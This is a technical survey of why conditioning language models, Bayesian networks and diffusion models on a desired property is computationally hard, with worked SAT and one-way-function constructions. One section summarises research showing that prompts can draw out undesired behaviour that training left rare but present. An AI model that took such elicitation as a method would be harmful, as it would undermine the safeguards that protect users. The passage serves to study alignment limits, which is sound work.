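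Computing these ratios exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments. Every satisfying assignment is equally likely under the conditioned model, so multiplying the next-token probabilities along any one of them gives 1/N, where N is the number of satisfying assignments. In the example, following 101 gives 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2, so there are two satisfying assignments.

### Sampling without the probabilities

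A sampler doesn't have to compute any of these numbers, and rejection sampling never does. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that under reasonable assumptions some distributions are easy to sample although their probabilities are hard to compute. In Pachet and Roy's proof, for example, running the base model once is enough to sample the length of its output, but the probability of the shorter length is #P-hard to compute. Their result on sampling therefore covers methods that adjust next-token probabilities from left to right, and leaves open whether some other exact sampler could avoid the counting.

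Exact sampling is NP-hard by any method, because a fast exact sampler would let us solve SAT quickly. Given a formula φ, we could run the sampler on the model built from φ and check whether the bits it returns satisfy φ. If φ has a solution, they do, because every output of the conditioned model contains a satisfying assignment. If φ has no solution, the conditioning event E has probability zero, so there is no conditioned distribution to sample from, and whatever the sampler returns fails the check.

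The construction uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, but it also works without them. This matters because softmax, the function that turns a neural network's scores into probabilities, never produces a zero, as Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. Suppose the model instead ends at position m+1 with probability 99% when the formula is true and 1% when it is false. In the example, P(E) becomes (2 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.01)/8 = 0.255. Given the two rates, the count of two can be calculated from 0.255, so computing P(E) exactly is still #P-hard.

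Sampling becomes easy, because P(E) is now at least 1% for every formula and rejection sampling takes at most a hundred draws on average. The samples no longer solve SAT because, when solutions are scarce, nearly all outputs of the right length come from assignments that don't satisfy the formula but were accepted by error. To make sampling hard again, the error rate has to shrink to about 2⁻ᵐ. A softmax can reach that rate with a gap of about 0.7m between its scores, so sampling can be NP-hard without any probability being exactly zero, but the model must be almost deterministic at one step.

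### The most probable output, and text with a gap

A developer might look for the model's most probable output instead of sampling. Pachet and Roy prove that this is also NP-hard, which is why they include the two filler tokens. An assignment that satisfies φ leads to one output with probability 2⁻ᵐ, while an assignment that fails leads to two outputs with half that probability each. In the example, two outputs have probability 1/8 and twelve have 1/16. So if φ has a solution, the most probable output contains one. The problem is still NP-hard if the developer fixes the length or allows only certain tokens at each position.

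Chen and colleagues had already found a similar result for simple recurrent networks, a type of neural network in practical use that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Finding the most probable string of polynomial length is NP-hard for these networks, even when their probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one over finite strings. Without that guarantee or a limit on length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some string has a probability above a given threshold. Because these networks have only one layer, Chen and colleagues expect the same results for more complicated ones.

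Filling a gap between two fixed pieces of text is hard for the same reason that fixing the length is hard. If no text precedes the gap, only the end-of-text token follows it, and the total length is given, the task is the one in the SAT construction. Any method that fills gaps exactly, from left to right, by reweighting a fixed model's next-token probabilities must therefore compute #P-hard quantities in some cases. Pachet and Roy observe that working systems change the task instead. Some developers train a separate model for filling gaps, while DeepBach, which composes Bach-style chorales, approximates the result by repeatedly resampling parts of the piece. The results can be musically good even if their probabilities differ from those under the conditioned base model.

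### The older result for Bayesian networks

Much of this argument is more than thirty years old. A Bayesian network describes random variables with a graph and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given each combination of values of its "parents" in the graph. A medical network might make a symptom depend on two diseases. It is easy to draw a random patient by sampling the diseases first and then the symptom. Reasoning back from the symptom to the diseases is conditioning, and Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact conditioning is NP-hard for networks in general.

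Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes*, present a construction by Park and Darwiche that also gives the count. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a further variable whose table is the truth table of that operator. The variable for the whole formula is then true with probability equal to the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, which is the same Z as in Pachet and Roy's model. Exact inference is therefore #P-hard, which is probably much worse than NP-hard. Huggins explains that a program with instant answers to #P problems could efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with NP and is thought to go far beyond it. The companion result also has a precedent, since *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that the most probable assignment is hard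 to find in these networks.

An autoregressive model is a Bayesian network in which every token has all the earlier tokens as parents, but Cooper's theorem does not already cover it, because the theorem measures the size of the problem by the total size of the network's tables. A token that depends on twenty earlier bits needs a table with about a million rows, and relative to tables that large, even listing every output counts as fast. Pachet and Roy instead require that the model have a short description from which a program can compute any next-token probability in polynomial time. A neural network meets the first part of this requirement, and its probabilities are quick to compute to any practical precision.

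### Conditional probabilities that no program can compute

Some conditional distributions are beyond any algorithm, however slow. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct a pair of random quantities that a program can sample to any accuracy, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. (This is Daniel Roy; Pachet's co-author is Pierre Roy.)

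In the construction, the sampler first picks a program N from a numbered list of all computer programs. It picks program 0 with probability 80%, program 1 with probability 16%, and so on, with each program a fifth as likely as the one before. It then writes a number X between 0 and 1 in binary. If program N is still running after k steps, digit k is a fair coin toss. If the program halts at step k, digit k is 1 with probability one third, and all later digits are fair again. The sampler can therefore produce digit k by running program N for at most k steps.

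Now suppose someone knows X and wants the probability of each program. If a program never halts, every digit is fair. If it halts at step k, the observed digits are 4/3 as likely as under fair tossing when digit k is 0, and 2/3 as likely when it is 1. Now compare any program with one known never to halt. Observing X leaves their relative odds unchanged if the first program never halts, and multiplies them by 4/3 or 2/3 if it does halt. An algorithm that computed even rough values of the conditional probabilities could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

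The argument depends on X having infinitely many digits. A language model with a limit on output length has a finite list of possible outputs, so a program can always compute its conditional probabilities by going through the list, although exact conditioning can still be too slow to be practical. Ackerman and colleagues make the same point about all finite distributions and warn that the computation may not be efficient. They also prove that a conditional distribution becomes computable if the observation includes independent random noise with a smooth enough distribution.

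### Why the theorem does not apply directly to one trained network

Pachet and Roy state that the model must be "part of the input". An instance of their problem consists of a model's description and a length, and each formula produces a different model. A polynomial-time algorithm has to work for all of them. Assuming that counting has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does this problem. Many individual models are still easy. For example, if a model ignores the formula and always stops after m bits, P(E) is 1.

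P(E) is a single number once the trained network's weights, the length limit, the prompt and the predicate are all fixed. Some very short program prints that number, even if nobody knows which program. If the prompt can vary, the answers still form a finite table. Formally, then, the problem takes constant time and can't be #P-hard. This doesn't help a developer, who has no way of filling in the table.

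If the model is fixed, a hardness result needs something else that can grow, such as the condition. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) treats inference with a fixed network and a varying query as a separate problem from inference with the network as input. The two problems can differ in difficulty, but fixing the model does not always make conditioning easy. For example, if a single program picks two large random primes, writes them down and then writes their product, conditioning it on a given product means factoring that product.

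*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same example in the opposite order, with the product first. A program can still generate the whole string easily by choosing the primes before it writes anything, but a model that works only from the text so far would have to factor the number it had just written. In the paper's setting, the next-token program may have any parameters and any prompt built in, as long as its size is polynomial in the length of the output, so limits proved this way hold regardless of how developers train the model.

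The problem can also grow through the prompt while the model stays fixed. Suppose a language model reliably follows the instruction to write a random assignment for a given formula, then stop if the assignment makes the formula true and otherwise add one more word. Conditioning its reply on the shorter length would require counting the formula's solutions. But the model would have to follow the instruction correctly for formulas of every size, and real networks have limited context and make mistakes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a developer who wants harmless answers from one particular network. It does rule out a fast method that guarantees exact conditioning for every model and every easily checked property, unless counting solutions is easy.

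## Does an approximate answer make it easier?

Few developers need exact conditioning. It would do no harm if an assistant told one joke slightly too often, or if an estimate of P(E) were off by 10%. Some ways of relaxing the problem make it much easier than others.

A relative estimate of a probability p is within a factor of 1+ε of p, and an additive estimate is within ε of p. A developer who needs outputs rather than estimates can ask for an approximate sampler, which draws from a distribution close to P(·|E), for example within a total variation distance of 1/4.

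### Additive estimates are easy, and useless for rare events

Sampling gives an additive estimate of P(E), which is the share of outputs drawn from the base model that have property E. With about 26,500 draws, this share is within 0.01 of P(E) with 99% confidence, whatever the model, the property or the length of the text. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that such sampling stays efficient as long as the permitted error shrinks no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of the problem's size.

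If P(E) is one in a million, though, those 26,500 draws contain no good output 97% of the time. The estimate is then zero, which is within 0.01 of the true value, but it would also be zero if good outputs did not exist. A developer can't use it to work out whether rejection sampling needs a million draws or a trillion. It doesn't help with generating text token by token either, because the next-token formula uses the ratio P(E|ua)/P(E|u). When both probabilities are near zero and each is uncertain by 0.01, their ratio could be almost anything.

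Estimating the number of solutions to a formula within a small enough additive error is as hard as counting them exactly. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) prove this in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*. If a formula φ has m variables and N solutions, and x is a new variable, then "x implies φ" has K = N + 2ᵐ solutions, because every assignment to φ's variables works when x is false. Two copies of this new formula with separate variables, joined by "and", have K² solutions. If an estimate of K² is off by at most K/2, its square root rounds to K, and subtracting 2ᵐ gives N.

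The three-variable formula used earlier has two solutions, so K is 10 and K² is 100. Any estimate of K² between 95 and 105 has a square root between 9.7 and 10.3, which rounds to K = 10 and gives N = 2. For a formula with a hundred variables, the trick works only if the error in the probability that a random assignment satisfies the doubled formula is at most about 10⁻³¹. Estimating probabilities to that accuracy is therefore as hard as exact counting.

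### Relative estimates and approximate samplers would solve SAT

An estimate of P(E) that is correct to within a constant factor is zero exactly when P(E) is zero. In the SAT construction, P(E) is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard, even if the permitted factor is a million.

The same construction rules out approximate samplers. When a formula φ has a solution, an exact sampler run on the model built from φ always returns one, so a sampler within total variation distance 1/4 of P(·|E) returns one with probability at least 3/4. If a solution exists, the chance that ten runs all fail to find one is less than one in a million, so ten runs almost certainly determine whether φ has a solution.

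The argument still works if 1/4 is replaced by any distance that is below 1 by at least an inverse polynomial in the size of the formula. For example, a sampler at distance 0.99 would still find a solution in one run out of a hundred, and 460 runs would find one with 99% probability. The base model is at distance 1 − P(E), so when P(E) is exponentially small, no fast method can do noticeably better on every model than ignoring the condition, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly.

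### Hardness when a good output is easy to find

That proof relies on a case where finding any good output is hard. An AI assistant can usually find one easily, since it can always refuse politely. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied formulas for which finding a solution is easy. They include monotone formulas, which contain no negations and so are true when every variable is true, and Horn formulas, whose clauses each contain at most one variable without a "not". Even approximately counting the solutions is intractable for most of the restricted classes he considered.

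Suppose a host has n possible guests, some of whom quarrel with each other, and prints r tickets for each guest. The base model sends each ticket independently with probability 1/2. The condition is that no two guests who quarrel with each other both receive tickets, which can be written using only clauses of the form "not a or not b". Sending no tickets always satisfies this condition.

A guest attends if at least one of their tickets arrives, which can happen in 2ʳ − 1 ways, so a particular party of s guests can occur in (2ʳ − 1)ˢ ways. Each additional guest multiplies this number by 2ʳ − 1. With r = n + 10, that factor is about a thousand times 2ⁿ, the maximum number of possible parties, so more than 99.9% of the acceptable outputs produce a party of the largest possible size. Finding such a party is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding a large group of mutual friends with friends and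 strangers swapped. A sampler within distance 1/4 of the conditioned distribution would find one about three times in four, and a rough relative estimate of P(E) would be enough to determine its size.

The base model here only tosses coins, so the difficulty comes entirely from the condition. A sampler that only had to produce acceptable outputs could send no tickets every time. Similarly, an assistant could refuse everything, which takes no computation and satisfies any predicate that accepts refusals. In cases like this, the hard part is avoiding bad outputs while remaining faithful to the base model.

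### Conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks

Cooper's 1990 theorem on Bayesian networks concerned exact inference. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability to within any additive error below one half. An error of at most one half is trivial to achieve by always answering 0.5. Kwisthout reports that their result holds even when only one variable is observed and no variable has more than three parents. Huggins adds that randomised algorithms don't help unless they can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with one-sided error.

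Additive estimates are easy for unconditional probabilities but can be hard for conditional ones, as a variation on the SAT construction shows. The model writes a random assignment of m bits. If the assignment satisfies φ, the model adds "yes". Otherwise it adds "no" with probability 2⁻ᵐ/1000 and "discard" the rest of the time. The condition is that the last word is not "discard". If φ has no solution, the conditional probability of "yes" is zero. If φ has at least one, "yes" is at least a thousand times likelier than "no", so its conditional probability is above 0.999. Conditioning increases the difference in the probability of "yes" between the two cases from as little as 2⁻ᵐ to nearly one, so even an estimate that is off by 0.49 distinguishes them.

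The construction needs probabilities extremely close to zero. In their later paper, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) tie the hardness to networks that allow such probabilities. According to Huggins, the problem is tractable when changing the values of a variable's parents changes the probability of each of its values by at most a factor B, and B grows no faster than a polynomial. Kwisthout notes that the number of observed variables must also be limited, since otherwise the problem is NP-hard for every B above 1.

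Both limits can be seen in a sampler that weights samples instead of rejecting them. At each observed variable, the sampler sets the variable to its observed value and multiplies the sample's weight by that value's probability. With one observed variable, no weight is more than B times another, so a modest number of samples gives a good average. With fifty observed variables and B = 2, weights can differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and a few rare samples may dominate the result. A strict predicate on a whole text resembles one observed variable with an unlimited B, because the finished text determines whether the predicate holds.

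### Approximate counting and sampling are equally hard

Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that relative estimation and near-uniform sampling are equally hard for self-reducible problems, which break down into smaller instances of themselves. SAT is self-reducible because fixing one variable leaves a formula with fewer variables. Conditioned generation is also self-reducible because, after the tokens u, the remaining task is to condition the model's continuation of u. *Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) proves both directions of this equivalence for matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoints, and the same arguments work for text.

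One can estimate P(E) with a sampler by first drawing many conditioned outputs and finding the most common first token. Its share of the samples estimates its conditioned probability. The procedure then fixes that token, samples again to find the most common second token, and continues to the end. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of P(x|E) for the resulting output x. The base model gives P(x), and P(E) = P(x)/P(x|E). If the tokens are bits, each share is at least about one half, so a moderate number of samples estimates it well. This works however small P(E) is. For example, if only one string of a hundred fair bits is acceptable, every share is 1, and the calculation gives P(E) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

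In the other direction, a sampler can use relative estimates of the continuation probabilities in the next-token formula, but their errors compound. If each estimate is within 0.01% of the truth, then after a thousand tokens the sampler may produce some outputs about 22% too often or too rarely. A final rejection step removes this distortion. The sampler can compute how likely it was to produce x and, from the base model and the estimate of P(E), how likely it should have been. It then rejects outputs more often the more they are overproduced, and needs about 1.2 attempts on average to get one it accepts.

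Errors of 1% per estimate can produce a distortion of several hundred million times, which makes the rejection step useless. The Sinclair-Jerrum random walk, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt to language models, tolerates larger errors by sometimes deleting tokens it has already written.

### What an oracle for NP would provide

Both approximate tasks become feasible with an oracle for NP, an imaginary subroutine that instantly determines whether a given formula has a solution. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the counting result to Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, who built on work by Larry Stockmeyer.

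The method adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint picks variables at random and requires that the number of true ones be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. This removes about half the solutions. If a formula has 1,000 solutions, five constraints leave about 31, ten leave about one, and fifteen usually leave none. The number of constraints at which the oracle starts to return "no solution" is therefore roughly the base-2 logarithm of the count. Repeating the test makes a large error unlikely. For a more precise estimate, one can join twenty copies of the formula, each with its own variables, which raises the count to its twentieth power. Estimating that power to within a factor of 4 gives the original count to within about 7%.

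This also covers conditioning a generative model. A program that samples from the model turns each string of random bits into one output, so running it on a string chosen uniformly from those that lead to good outputs gives a sample from P(·|E). *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) shows how to make this choice exactly uniform with an NP oracle. The earlier method needed a stronger oracle or was only nearly uniform. An exact sampler therefore doesn't have to solve #P-hard problems, although Pachet and Roy's theorem left open the possibility that it did. An NP oracle is enough if a program can quickly test whether an output is good.

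In practice, SAT solvers can replace the oracle, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that counters built this way handle formulas with almost a million variables. A language model would need a far larger formula, because the formula would have to encode every arithmetic step of the network, and a model with ten billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a thousand tokens.

Approximation makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. Approximate conditioning is only slightly harder than NP, while exact counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. *Improved separation between quantum and classical computers for sampling and functional tasks* (Marshall, Aaronson and Dunjko, 2024) gives evidence that this gap is real. It proves that if approximate counting could replace exact counting for programs that make all their counting queries at once,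 the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

### Postselection as free conditioning

Postselection is an imaginary power that lets a computer condition on an event without extra computation, by discarding every run of a program in which the event fails to occur, however rare the event is. *Post-selected classical query complexity* (Cade, 2018) defines the corresponding complexity class, PostBPP, using two fast randomised programs, A and B. B must output 1 with positive probability. Given that B outputs 1, A must output 1 with probability at least 2/3 when the correct answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no.

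The model that writes "yes", "no" or "discard" shows that SAT is in this class. B outputs 1 when the last word isn't "discard", and A outputs 1 when it is "yes". PostBPP is also called BPP-path, because an equivalent definition counts a program's possible paths equally even if they have different lengths. A program can then give a path more weight by splitting it into many longer ones. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* imitates postselection by splitting the paths that have the desired property until they vastly outnumber the others.

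The known containments place PostBPP quite precisely:

- It contains every problem that a polynomial-time program can solve with one batch of questions to an NP oracle, all chosen before any answer arrives, as *Adaptivity vs Postselection* (2016) notes. It also contains MA, a randomised version of NP.
- It lies inside BPP^NP, the problems that a randomised polynomial-time program can solve when it may choose each question to the oracle after seeing earlier answers. It also lies inside PP, where the task is to decide whether more than half of a program's random runs accept.

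Shaltiel and Umans (2006), in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, show that if certain exponential-time problems are as hard as theorists expect, PostBPP equals the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one batch of questions to an NP oracle. Conditioning that took no extra computation would then let an efficient classical computer solve exactly those problems. Quantum computers would gain more, because quantum postselection is as powerful as PP, which corresponds to exact counting.

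### Which error matters for safety

Total variation distance does not account for how harmful an error is. Suppose one approximate sampler never produces a bad output but tells one joke 0.01 percentage points too often and another too rarely by the same amount. A second sampler matches the conditioned distribution except that one in 10,000 of its outputs is bad. Both are at distance 0.0001 from the conditioned distribution.

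The leftover bad behaviour matters more once the model receives a context (the text before its reply). The second sampler's distribution can be written as a mixture, with weight 1/10,000 on a badly behaved component and the rest on a well-behaved one. By Bayes' rule, a context multiplies the odds of the bad component by how many times likelier that context is under the bad component than under the good one. If it is 10,000 times likelier, odds of 1 to 9,999 become about even, and the probability of bad behaviour rises to about 50%. Reducing the bad component's weight to 1/100,000 lowers that probability to about 9%, but a context that is 100,000 times likelier under the bad component brings it back to about 50%.

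Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Under their assumptions, if training makes an undesired behaviour rare without removing it, some prompts will make the model likely to show it. The main assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad component adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence for it. With a further assumption, they extend the result to models that have a protective prompt before the user's text. If the context window is short enough to limit the total evidence, a sufficiently small remaining weight on the bad component could stay small.

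A guarantee for average use does not carry over to unusual contexts. A sampler may be within 0.0001 of the ideal distribution over prompts and replies together and yet always answer badly to a prompt that comes up less than once in 10,000 conversations. Relative accuracy is much more robust. If the sampler gives every output a probability within a factor of 1+ε of its target, it never produces bad outputs, because their target probability is zero. In any context that the target distribution allows, the conditional probabilities are also correct to within a factor of (1+ε)².

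Drawing several outputs and returning the best one makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't eliminate it, and Wolf and colleagues prove that this method also fails against some prompts. If each of ten independent replies is bad half the time, all ten are bad only about once in a thousand times. If another context makes each reply bad 99.9% of the time, all ten are bad 99% of the time, so even the best is bad. A sampler that tests its replies and returns nothing when all ten fail never returns a bad reply, whatever the context, provided that the test makes no mistakes.

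## Are typical cases hard, or only contrived ones?

NP-hardness and #P-hardness concern only the worst case. A method could fail on a few strange formulas and still handle every condition a developer would choose, so Pachet and Roy's proofs don't rule out conditioning being easy in practice.

Cryptographers face the same problem, because a cipher has to protect keys picked at random. They solve it with one-way functions, which are hard to invert on typical outputs. The same functions can be used to construct base models that are hard to condition on typical conditions.

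### Conditioning as inversion

Let f be a one-way function, and suppose the base model outputs a random n-bit string s followed by f(s). Sampling from this model takes n coin tosses and one evaluation of f. Let z be the f(s) part of one such sample. If we condition the model on its output ending in z, every sample starts with a string s′ such that f(s′) = z, so drawing one sample inverts f at z. Since z came from a random s, a fast sampler that succeeded on even 1% of such conditions would show that f is not one-way.

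As in the SAT construction, an approximate sampler would be just as damaging, because anyone can recognise a correct s′ by computing f(s′).

Jermyn's condition that a text begin with the prime factors of a given large number is of this kind, since a sampler has to factor the number to meet it. The number now has to be larger than it did until recently. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs) to factor an 896-bit number, the second record in 16 days. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* puts the work at about 30 GPU-years and estimates that 1,024 bits would take thirty times as much. Even 1,024 bits is no longer a comfortable margin, since *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two ways to reduce the cost.

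A 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits) is a better choice. Factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, according to the tracking site's extrapolation from the best published method. Rejection sampling would take far longer, because a model that wrote two random 1,024-bit primes would hit the right pair about once in 10⁶¹⁰ attempts. Factoring algorithms are still too slow, even though they exploit the structure of numbers to avoid nearly all of that work.

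There is some doubt about 2,048 bits as well. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had exposed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, which could include RSA, which relies on factoring. If RSA is affected, the argument can use another one-way function instead. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

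Several of those standards rely on lattice problems, which have been tested separately. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, describes a new quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattice problems, but running it would take far more computing resources than is practical. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

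### Reversing the order of the text

If the base model wrote f(s) before s, the user could supply f(s) as a prompt, but the base model would then have to solve the hard problem of finding s from f(s). The same difficulty arose with the product of two primes, and Arnon and colleagues prove that it arises for every one-way function.

Suppose a left-to-right model continues a typical prompt f(s) with a correct inverse with probability p. The true distribution always gives a correct inverse, so its KL divergence from the model's distribution is at least log(1/p). If f is one-way, no model of polynomial size gets within log n bits of the true distribution once n is large, because it would invert f too often. For n = 256, a model within 8 bits would invert f with probability at least 1/256. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a stronger bound for a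 similar distribution: every efficient autoregressive model falls short by an amount proportional to the length of the output.

Hardness of this kind requires one-way functions. Mazor and Pass's paper uses the classic result that if one-way functions do not exist, every distribution that a fast program can sample has an approximately accurate next-bit predictor. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) gives a version for quantum computers. If no one-way function resists quantum attack, then for any fast program that outputs an observed part and a hidden part, a fast quantum algorithm can sample the hidden part given the observed part. This holds for infinitely many input lengths, with an average error as small as any chosen inverse polynomial.

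That average weights each condition by how often the program itself produces it. If only one output in 10³⁰ shows good behaviour, a sampler could fail completely on the condition "good" and still have a tiny average error. Conditioning on rare predicates could therefore still be hard even if one-way functions don't exist.

### Building the obstacle into a diffusion model

The pair (s, f(s)) looks nothing like the output of a real generator. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, build the same obstacle into diffusion models, the leading type of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the gradient of log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the distribution of images after adding Gaussian noise of width σ. This gradient is the direction in which the image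 becomes more probable fastest. (The literature calls it a score, but it is unrelated to the reward scores of a tilted distribution.)

The condition is a set of noisy measurements. An MRI scanner, for example, supplies m measurements, each a weighted sum of the image's d pixel values plus noise. The user wants an image drawn from the model's distribution given those measurements, which is called posterior sampling. Diffusion needs the gradient for this conditioned distribution at every level of noise added to the image. With no added noise, Bayes' rule gives that gradient as the model's own gradient plus a simple term for the measurements. This gave some reason to expect a fast method, but the formula does not carry over to noisy images.

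Gupta and colleagues want a distribution that is easy for a diffusion model to represent, so that any difficulty must come from the conditioning. They call a distribution "well-modelled" if its spread is bounded and, for every noise width σ from d^(−C) to d^C, a polynomial-size neural network computes the gradient with mean squared error below 1/(d^C σ²). The constant C sets the required accuracy. Earlier theorems guarantee that a diffusion model samples such a distribution in polynomial time.

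The plain pair (s, f(s)), with its bits written as +1 and −1, may not be well-modelled. With little noise, each point lies close to a single valid pair, and a network can compute the gradient by rounding to that pair. With more noise, many valid pairs contribute to the gradient, and a small network may be unable to add them up.

Their solution encodes f(s) in a form that moderate noise erases. Each bit becomes a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to the points of a fine grid. For a bit of +1, the grid is the multiples of ε, and for −1 it is shifted by half a step. This offset is the grid's phase. With ε = 0.1, a +1 might appear as 0.30 or −1.20, and a −1 as 0.35 or −1.15. Measuring the numbers to within 0.01 reveals every bit, but adding noise of width 0.1 makes the distributions for +1 and −1 differ by less than one part in ten million.

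The network can then handle every noise level. The construction keeps the values that encode different strings s far apart, so at low noise the network can recover s, compute f(s) and determine which grids apply. The grids are erased at a much lower noise level than the one that blurs the strings together, so the network doesn't need f(s) once the strings are blurred.

To invert f at z, an attacker draws a number from the matching grid for each bit of z, adds measurement noise and gives the results to the posterior sampler. The attacker then rounds the part of the output that encodes s to get a candidate inverse. Gupta and colleagues prove that this succeeds at least a quarter of the time, even if the sampler fails on a tenth of measurements and, on the rest, comes within 0.1 of a correct sample only nine times in ten.

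### How slow conditioning must be

Gupta and colleagues derive two lower bounds from this construction. The first assumes only that one-way functions exist. For any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2, posterior sampling for some well-modelled distribution then takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of d. The second bound assumes that some one-way function on m bits takes exponential time to invert, in which case posterior sampling takes time at least 2^(cm) for some constant c above zero. Factoring would not support this stronger assumption, because the best known algorithms for it take less than exponential time.

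The result also holds for shallow networks under a mild assumption, because constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions.

Rejection sampling gives an upper bound on the running time. It generates unconditioned images and accepts each with a probability that falls as the image departs from the measurements. If the measurement noise has width β, an image matches one measurement with probability roughly β and all m with probability roughly β^m. The running time is therefore about (1/β)^m, up to a constant factor inside the bracket and a polynomial factor in d. For β = 0.1 and twenty measurements, rejection sampling needs roughly 10²⁰ images.

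In the hard examples, β shrinks slowly as d grows, so the upper bound is 2^(O(m log log d)). For an image with a million values, log log d is only about 4, so the exponents of the two bounds are close, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that rejection sampling is about the best one can hope for in general. The constant c still matters in practice, because the theorem allows a running time of either 2^(0.1m) or 2^m steps. With 200 measurements, the first is about a million steps and the second is about 10⁶⁰.

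The bounds also apply to particle methods, which keep many partly generated images, copy those that fit the measurements and drop the others. These methods converge to the correct distribution as the number of particles grows. But if a polynomial number were always enough, they would be fast posterior samplers, which the lower bound rules out. Under the stronger assumption, the number of particles must grow exponentially with m. The same limit applies to particle methods for text, since (s, f(s)) can be written as text.

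### What later work has changed

The lower bounds still stand, and a November 2026 survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, repeats them as the current position. Later papers study which distributions the bounds don't apply to. Gupta and colleagues raised this question themselves, noting that people use approximate posterior samplers every day and seem to get decent results.

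Xun, Gupta and Price, who helped prove the hardness result, call the hard distribution "adversarial, bizarre" in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) and expect real images to be much better behaved. Their algorithm provably runs in polynomial time when the distribution is log-concave, which rules out separate peaks. It can also handle distributions that are nearly log-concave only near typical points, provided it receives a rough estimate of x as well as the measurements. For example, the distribution of points scattered closely around a circle is nearly log-concave on a short piece of the ring, though far from log-concave as a whole.

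For MRI, older reconstruction methods can supply the rough estimate. In a simplified version of the hard example, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 would reveal every bit of s, leaving only Gaussian noise to sample. Xun and Price conclude that the hardness "may only lie in localizing x". This helps with imaging, where localising often takes little computation, but not with a hidden key, because finding the key's approximate location is the same as finding the key.

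*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) gives guarantees even for conditioned distributions with several peaks. The error depends on the model's accuracy and on a measure of the mismatch between the model's predictions and the measurements. If one-way functions exist, any such guarantee must contain some quantity that becomes very large on the examples Gupta and colleagues construct.

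Other work suggests that conditioning can be hard even when the base distribution is simple. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a result by Bruna and Han in which the base distribution is a set of independent fair coin flips. Conditioning it can produce an Ising model, a physicist's model of interacting magnets, which is hard to sample from under standard assumptions. All the difficulty comes from the condition, as in the example of the quarrelling guests.

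### Which kinds of good behaviour inherit the hardness

In the cryptographic examples, the condition fixes the result of a computation and the sampler has to find the input. Developers set the same kind of condition when they ask for a key that decrypts a message, a proof that a checker accepts, or a sample of the probable causes of an observation. Such conditions could also arise for Scientist AI, which conditions beliefs on data. If its data included a securely encrypted file and enough information to determine the key in principle, exact conditioning would reveal the file's contents, but no fast approximation could.

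Tone and refusal need not involve any hidden computation. If a tenth of the base model's replies are polite, rejection sampling takes ten draws on average to find a polite one.

Conditioning can be much easier when the condition allows the model to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the decryption of c?", to which "I don't know" is a valid answer. Suppose a base model invents a decryption 99% of the time and answers "I don't know" 1% of the time. Rejection sampling can condition this model on saying nothing false in about a hundred draws, and the result is nearly always "I don't know". If the condition instead requires the correct decryption, the sampler has to break the cipher.

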